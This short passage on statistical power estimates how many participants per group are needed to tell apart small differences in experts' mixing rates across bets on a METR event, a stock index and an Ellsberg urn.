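Smaller differences need much larger samples. If only 25% of experts mixed at several odds on the METR event, distinguishing that rate from 15% would take 250 people per group. Distinguishing the 32% for the stock index from the 40% for the Ellsberg urn would take more than 560 per group.
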